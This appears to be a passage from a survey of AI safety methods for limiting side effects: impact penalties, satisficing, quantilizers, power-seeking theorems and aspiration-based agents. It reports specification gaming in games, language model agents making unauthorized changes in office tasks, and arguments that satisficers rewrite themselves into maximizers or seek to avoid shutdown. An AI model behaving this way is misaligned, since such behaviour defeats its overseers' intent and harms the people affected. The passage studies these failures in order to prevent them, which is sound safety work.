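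The method does not limit the cost of the original actions. On the delivery robot's task, plans B, C and E break nothing, so the planner may return any of them, including E, which has a cost of 40.

### Trading plan cost against changed facts

In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025) minimize plan cost plus ω times the number of changed facts. In the delivery robot example, if a broken vase counts as one changed fact, the planner chooses A when ω is below 1 and B when it is above 1.

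They tested two ways of counting changes. The exact version checks every fact at the end, much as Klassen and colleagues do. The approximate version penalizes each action for the facts it changes from their initial values. It is simpler but can penalize temporary changes. If a robot opens a door and later closes it, the approximate version penalizes the opening even though the door ends up closed.

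With A* and the LM-cut heuristic, the ordinary planner solved 948 of 1,847 tasks. The modified versions solved fewer:

| Version | ω = 0.001 | ω = 1 | ω = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 884 | 893 | 863 |
| Exact | 138 | 123 | 123 |

Most of the ordinary planner's optimal plans were already no more disruptive than the alternatives. With ω at 0.001, the number of changes mainly breaks ties between plans of equal cost, and the exact version found a less disruptive plan for 10% of the tasks it solved. With ω at 1,000, it did so for 37%. In one satellite task, raising the plan cost from 9 to 12 reduced the changes from 8 to 3. A planner can thus avoid some side effects without any slack, but avoiding others requires a higher-cost plan.

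### Deciding which changes matter

All these methods need someone to specify what matters, or a way to learn it. Even counting every changed fact will miss a broken vase if the model has no variable for it. Protecting other agents' goals requires a list of those goals, and Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could cause more disruption to others.

One response is to preserve options in general. Relative reachability penalizes actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach other states. Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable, so the penalty applies even if nobody has specified that vases are valuable, though the model must still include them. Attainable utility preservation instead penalizes large changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of auxiliary goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds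 on this method and replaces its fixed penalty weight with one the system adjusts during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes early results with such penalties as promising for some side effects but identifies important challenges. The agent's behaviour depends on the state chosen for comparison and on how the method measures change. Klassen and colleagues add that preserving the agent's own options may not protect anyone else's. For example, a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents cannot.

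Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, expect that planners with models learned from data may face incomplete goals more often, because users will not think of everything the planner could change. But such models may also be detailed enough for a planner to notice side effects that its users overlooked.

The right order of objectives can also vary with context. Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, give the example of a car that should put travel time first on a highway and pedestrian safety first in a busy city. Their method infers from expert demonstrations which order applies where. It computes a policy for each order, combines the policies, and checks that the car can reach its destination from every state, since policies computed separately could send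 it in circles.

A strict prohibition is more suitable than slack for harm that a plan must never cause, though somebody still has to specify what is prohibited. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) let the user state a condition that must stay false throughout the plan. Their planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to a violation, so it can discard them early.

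Language model agents face the same requirement in recent tests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specified which changes were permitted. For example, an agent asked to cancel one meeting in a series was not allowed to cancel the whole series. The agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs, but 12.8% of these successful runs included an unauthorized change. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, where the test counted any change made before asking for clarification as unauthorized. Without those requests, the figure was 4.1%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal almost equally often, at 88.1% and 87.6%, but made unauthorized changes in 7.5% and 23.9% of all runs, respectively.

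*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language model agents that could grant each other favors, some of which risked harming an absent team. A penalty for harmful favors reduced the rate of harm among the risky ones from 43.9% to 24.1%. But it also reduced the share of favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesting agents' success rate fell by the same amount. Automatic reports of downstream errors instead seemed to help agents keep granting favors while choosing safer ways to carry them out.

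## Quantilizers and satisficing agents that accept less to limit harm

The planners in the previous section can only avoid side effects that they have some way to detect. Some AI safety researchers have looked for ways to limit harms that nobody has specified in advance. They worry that people can usually describe what they want only roughly, and that a system that maximizes such a description tends to find the cases where it is wrong. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives examples. A program learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing game by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

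An agent that settled for a lower score might not go to such extremes. It would be satisficing to limit harm, whereas planners satisfice to make problems tractable, which can increase harm. Accepting slightly worse plans lets a planner solve larger tasks, so the system does more and can cause more damage in total. Suppose an optimal planner can schedule 20 deliveries before a shift starts and a satisficing planner can schedule 200. If each delivery has a 3% chance of breaking something, the expected number of breakages rises from 0.6 to 6.

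Turner and Tadepalli (2022) make a related point about learning algorithms in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to get past traps in many rooms, the DQN algorithm never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could direct it to the others. Go-Explore, which explores much more of the game, can probably learn to reach many different outcomes, depending on the reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect the same of powerful planning algorithms. A method that saves computation can therefore let a system do more things, including harmful ones.

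### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that a threshold may not restrain an agent that can rewrite itself. His satisficer is satisfied once its expected utility reaches a set level. For example, if it values every paperclip equally and its target is nine, it can stop when it is 90% sure that it has made ten.

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. Replacing a satisficer with a maximizer of the same utility function therefore gives an expected utility at least as high. If a satisficer has a complicated strategy that meets its target, it can also meet the target by turning itself into a maximizer, which may be simpler for an agent that can easily rewrite itself.

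An agent that cannot change its own code might build a maximizer instead. Suppose the delivery robot can switch on, at a cost of 1, a second robot that always takes the lowest-cost route. The parcel then arrives at a total cost of 1 + 10 = 11. A bounded-cost search with a budget of 12 would accept this plan, even though the second robot breaks the vase by the main door.

A satisficer that can already meet its target gains nothing by becoming a maximizer, so it has no reason to prefer that option either. The title of Armstrong's essay is therefore stronger than his argument. Whether the agent becomes a maximizer depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans, as in a planner.

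A reader of Armstrong's essay gave an example where the agent does have a reason to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10.

| Sally's rule after winning the toss | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|
| Take the first acceptable prize | (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 |
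| Choose either acceptable prize at random | (8 + 9.5)/2 = 8.75 |
| Maximize | (8 + 10)/2 = 9 |

Only the maximizer meets the target, so Sally rewrites herself before the toss. Other readers replied that she could choose a strategy in advance and commit to refusing the 9 paperclips. She then wouldn't need to rewrite herself, but in this game she would behave exactly as a maximizer would. She would still differ from a maximizer in games where several strategies meet her target.

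The argument also depends on applying the threshold to expected utility. An agent with this threshold would accept a 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10. If paperclips beyond the ninth had no value to the agent, it would prefer 9 for certain, and a paperclip maximizer that took the gamble would be a bad replacement for it. Armstrong answers that such an agent is already a maximizer with a bounded utility function. It might go to great lengths to become more confident that it has 9, for instance by counting them obsessively.

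A threshold restrains an agent most when the agent can meet it comfortably. A comment on *When to use quantilization*, an essay about the method described below, gives a human example. If a school pays a bonus to every teacher whose students score above a certain mark, good teachers can teach normally and expect to get it, but bad teachers still have an incentive to teach to the test.

### Thresholds and power-seeking

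Turner and Tadepalli asked whether satisficing would make an agent less likely to seek power, by which they mean keeping many options open. Their satisficer picks with equal probability among all outcomes whose utility is at least a threshold t. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die at once, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these outcomes in any of the six possible orders, and t is 3.

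| Utility of dying | Arrangements | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |
| 5 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
| 10 | 2 | Never | Half the time |

Averaged over the six arrangements, both agents survive two thirds of the time. Each outcome has each utility equally often, so any rule that depends only on utilities chooses each outcome equally often on average, and the agent survives in two of the three. The same holds for an agent that minimizes utility. If staying switched on leaves 99 outcomes open and shutting down leaves one, any such rule keeps the agent on in 99% of cases on average.

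Turner and Tadepalli compare two sets of outcomes, where the larger contains n copies of the smaller. In Pac-Man, n is 2, because swapping death with the cherry or with the apple turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. They prove that, for any utility function, at least n times as many rearrangements make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set as make it more likely to choose from the smaller. This holds for every decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

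A planner that stops at the first acceptable plan doesn't satisfy this assumption, because its choice depends partly on the order of its search. The theorem also requires that swapping the outcomes leaves the agent with the same set of options. Turner and Tadepalli add that their results do not prove that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over people, and that the results would not be a concern for an agent whose goals match human interests.

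In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes an earlier theorem about maximizers that Turner and Tadepalli generalized. He objects that an agent acts on its own values, not rearrangements of them. Counting rearrangements is informative only if the agent's training could easily have produced them, a question the theorem does not address.

He also shows that the count depends heavily on how the task is described. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent can do nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 900 outcomes and staying on has 99, then by the same count, the agent ends up in Dreamland about 90% of the time. If that prediction is right, designers can easily make agents safe. But if a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one state,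 counting states was always a poor guide to its behavior.

Thorstad also distinguishes keeping options open from disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. In the theorem, power means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want it in order to save the whales.

These objections count against using the theorem to estimate how dangerous a real agent would be, but they don't show that thresholds make agents safer. If some process produced agents with randomly rearranged utilities, a satisficer would, on average, keep its options open as often as a maximizer.

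### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor proposed a different way to accept less in her 2016 paper on quantilizers. Besides an objective, a quantilizer has a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action. It might, for example, reflect how likely a person is to take each action. The quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of this distribution. For plans with costs, it works as follows:

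1. Rank the plans from cheapest to most expensive.
2. Keep plans from the top of the list until their base probabilities add up to q. If the last one goes over, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
3. Divide the kept probabilities by q, so that they add up to 1, and draw a plan.

Suppose human couriers make the delivery robot's trip with the base probabilities in the table. They seldom use the main door or the ramp, because they can see the vases.

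| Plan | Cost | Breaks a vase | Base | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Cost minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 |
| B | 11 | No | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 14 | No | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 20 | Yes | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 40 | No | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chance of breaking a vase** | | | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 |
| **Average cost** | | | 26.29 | 13.38 | 10.90 | 10 |

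With q = 0.1, the robot's average cost is within 9% of optimal, and it breaks a vase in a tenth of its deliveries, compared with half when it chooses at random among plans within a budget of 12. The robot has no information about vases in either case, but the quantilizer breaks fewer because it samples from the behavior of cautious couriers.

Taylor's guarantee is that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base's. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and h(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does. An action that the quantilizer keeps whole has Q(a) = D(a)/q. One that it keeps in part has less than that, and one that it drops has 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action, and

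```
expected harm = Σ Q(a)·h(a)
              ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·h(a)
              = (1/q) · Σ D(a)·h(a)
```

The last sum is the base's expected harm. For the robot, the bound is 0.03/0.1 = 0.30 when q is 0.1, and 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 when q is 0.5. The actual figures of 0.10 and 0.02 are lower because plan D accounts for most of the base's harm, and its cost is too high for it to be selected. The proof uses no information about which actions are harmful.

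Without such information, no other rule can offer the same guarantee and a better expected score. If a rule chooses some action t times as often as the base does, and all the harm comes from that action, the rule's expected harm is t times the base's. To guarantee at most 1/q times the base's expected harm, a rule must therefore keep every action's probability at or below D(a)/q. Within that limit, a rule scores best by giving the best actions as much probability as allowed, which is what a quantilizer does. The cost minimizer chooses plan A 100 times as often as the couriers do, so its expected harm could be up to 100 times theirs.

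The guarantee also partly answers Armstrong. *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by MIRI, the research institute where she worked, points out that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the couriers never switch on a second robot, doing so has a base probability of 0, so the quantilizer never chooses it.

### When the guarantee applies

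Carey examined the guarantee's assumptions about effects that the objective leaves out. The guarantee works best when these effects can only be harmful. Suppose couriers who take plan C also check a fire exit on the way, although the task description does not mention this check. With q = 0.1, the robot never takes plan C, so nobody checks the exit. If hidden benefits can be worth up to c per action, the quantilizer's guaranteed performance falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, or 9c for q = 0.1.

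If hidden harm is limited but hidden benefits are not, either maximizing the objective or imitating the base gives a better guarantee than quantilizing. If neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee. *When to use quantilization* treats this case as the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because any action could have large and complicated consequences. It leaves open whether some narrower but important tasks meet Taylor's assumptions.

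Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, with objectives that left out part of what the designer wanted:

| Game | Recorded human runs | Objective given to the program | What the designer wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Be as far to the right as possible | Reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Lean forward | Stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

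In all three tasks, a program that learned to maximize the objective exploited it. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper fell over, and the pinball program trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate the best fraction of the human runs, came closer than the maximizers to what the designer wanted.

The quantilizers did not do much better than imitating all the runs. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than plain imitation, but those with a larger q were not. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Taylor's guarantee applied only in Video Pinball. Carey notes that it would not carry over exactly even there, because the programs had only a sample of human runs and learned to imitate them imperfectly.

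### Where the base distribution comes from

A base distribution can come from recorded human behaviour, as in these games, or from a language model that generates possible answers. A program can then draw ten answers and keep the highest-scoring one. This approximates a quantilizer and has a similar guarantee. An answer must be among the ten to be returned, so its probability of being returned is at most ten times its base probability. With the couriers' distribution, the best of ten plans breaks a vase about 9.6% of the time, compared with 10% for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

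The guarantee is weak if the base often causes harm. If the robot's base gives each of the five plans a probability of 0.2, the base breaks a vase 40% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.4 breaks one 50% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem also covers quantilizers with a uniform base over plans, so a uniform base gives no protection against the tendency they describe. The theorem does not cover quantilizers with other bases.

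*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses a uniform choice in a setting where an agent sees a false reward in some states. The agent first visits every state, then picks uniformly at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 50 states pass the threshold and 2 of them have false rewards, the agent ends up in a state with a false reward 4% of the time. A maximizer would end up in one every time if the highest observed reward was false. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent's average loss becomes small when few states are corrupt. But the method is unsuitable where a single visit can do lasting damage, because the agent must visit every state before it chooses.

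The robot's operator can also undo the guarantee by rerunning the quantilizer until it returns a plan that costs 10, because the result is then always plan A.

### Repeated choices and rare, severe harm

With q = 0.1, the robot has an 88% chance of breaking at least one vase in 20 independent deliveries, compared with 46% for the couriers, assuming someone replaces the broken ones. The expected number of broken vases is 2 for the robot and 0.6 for the couriers, so the bound still holds for harm that adds up.

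Quantilization can fail when harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual decisions in a row, and people make all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each decision ten times as likely, and all three together a thousand times as likely. MIRI's summary lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers do badly.

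The robot could instead quantilize once, over whole sequences of decisions, which restores the factor of ten. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for quantilizing decisions over time, under an assumption about the independence of costs. Quantilizing in this setting is therefore not fundamentally harder than optimizing.

For rare but severe harm, a user may need a base that is very unlikely to cause it to begin with. If the base causes a catastrophe once in a million uses, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in every 10,000. The user could raise q to reduce the risk, but then the system does little better than the base. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer built on a generative model, such as a language model, is more dangerous than the model to the extent that it is more powerful. If only one in a billion of the model's answers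 solves a hard scientific problem, finding one reliably takes a q of about one in a billion. The bound on expected harm is then a billion times the base's expected harm. Drawing enough answers would also take a great deal of computing.

That is a worst case, and the actual increase depends on whether harmful answers tend to score well. If a user knows that harmful answers cluster at the top, a quantilizer can skip the top as well as the bottom. With the couriers' distribution, leaving out the best 1% and drawing from the next 9% always gives plan B. According to a reply in *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution*, this is fine if most of the risk comes from such extreme cases and a 99th-percentile action is good enough for the task. But if the vase had stood by the side door instead, the robot would have broken it every time.

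### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

A quantilizer still prefers better scores, though only within limits. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop this preference in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agents have an aspiration, a target for the expected value of one or more quantities. In the simplest version, which *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces, the agent has to make the expected value of a single quantity equal to a given number, so exceeding that number also counts as missing the target.

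Suppose the delivery robot has to achieve an expected cost of 12. It first works out which total costs remain possible after each first step:

| First step | Total costs still possible |
|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 to 11 |
| Courtyard | 14 to 20 |
| Straight to the office | 40 |

None of these ranges includes 12, so the robot has to choose its first step at random. It can enter the corridor with probability 2/3 and set a new target of 11, or enter the courtyard with probability 1/3 and set a new target of 14. The average target is (2 × 11 + 14)/3 = 12. From the corridor, the robot then has to take the side door (plan B), and from the courtyard, it has to take the stairs (plan C).

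Dima and colleagues' algorithm passes targets forward in this way and makes sure each new target is achievable. With several quantities, such as cost and noise, the achievable combinations form a many-sided region instead of a range. The algorithm approximates this region with simplices (triangles and their equivalents in other dimensions).

An agent can usually meet its target in more than one way. The robot could also take plans A and C half the time each, which has the same expected cost but breaks a vase in half the deliveries. Dima and colleagues use this freedom to choose actions by separate safety criteria. These criteria are heuristic, so the guarantee covers only the target. To favour B over A, at least one criterion would have to depend on some difference between the side door and the main door.

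An aspiration also changes Armstrong's argument. If the robot replaced itself with a cost minimizer, its expected cost would be 10 and it would miss its target of 12. However, it could still switch on the second robot two thirds of the time, at a total cost of 11, and take plan C otherwise. That mix has an expected cost of exactly 12, so a safety criterion would have to rule it out.
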